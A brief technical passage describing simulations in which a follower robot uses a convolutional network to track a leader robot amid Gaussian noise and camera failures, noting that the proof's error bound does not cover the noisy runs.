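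In the simulations, one robot headed for a fixed target and a second followed it, using a convolutional network to estimate the first robot's position. The simulations included Gaussian noise in the robots' states, and the follower's camera failed half the time. Both robots avoided the obstacle in the two runs shown, and the controller also succeeded in tests with simulated clouds. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the proof's bound on the error does not hold in the noisy runs.
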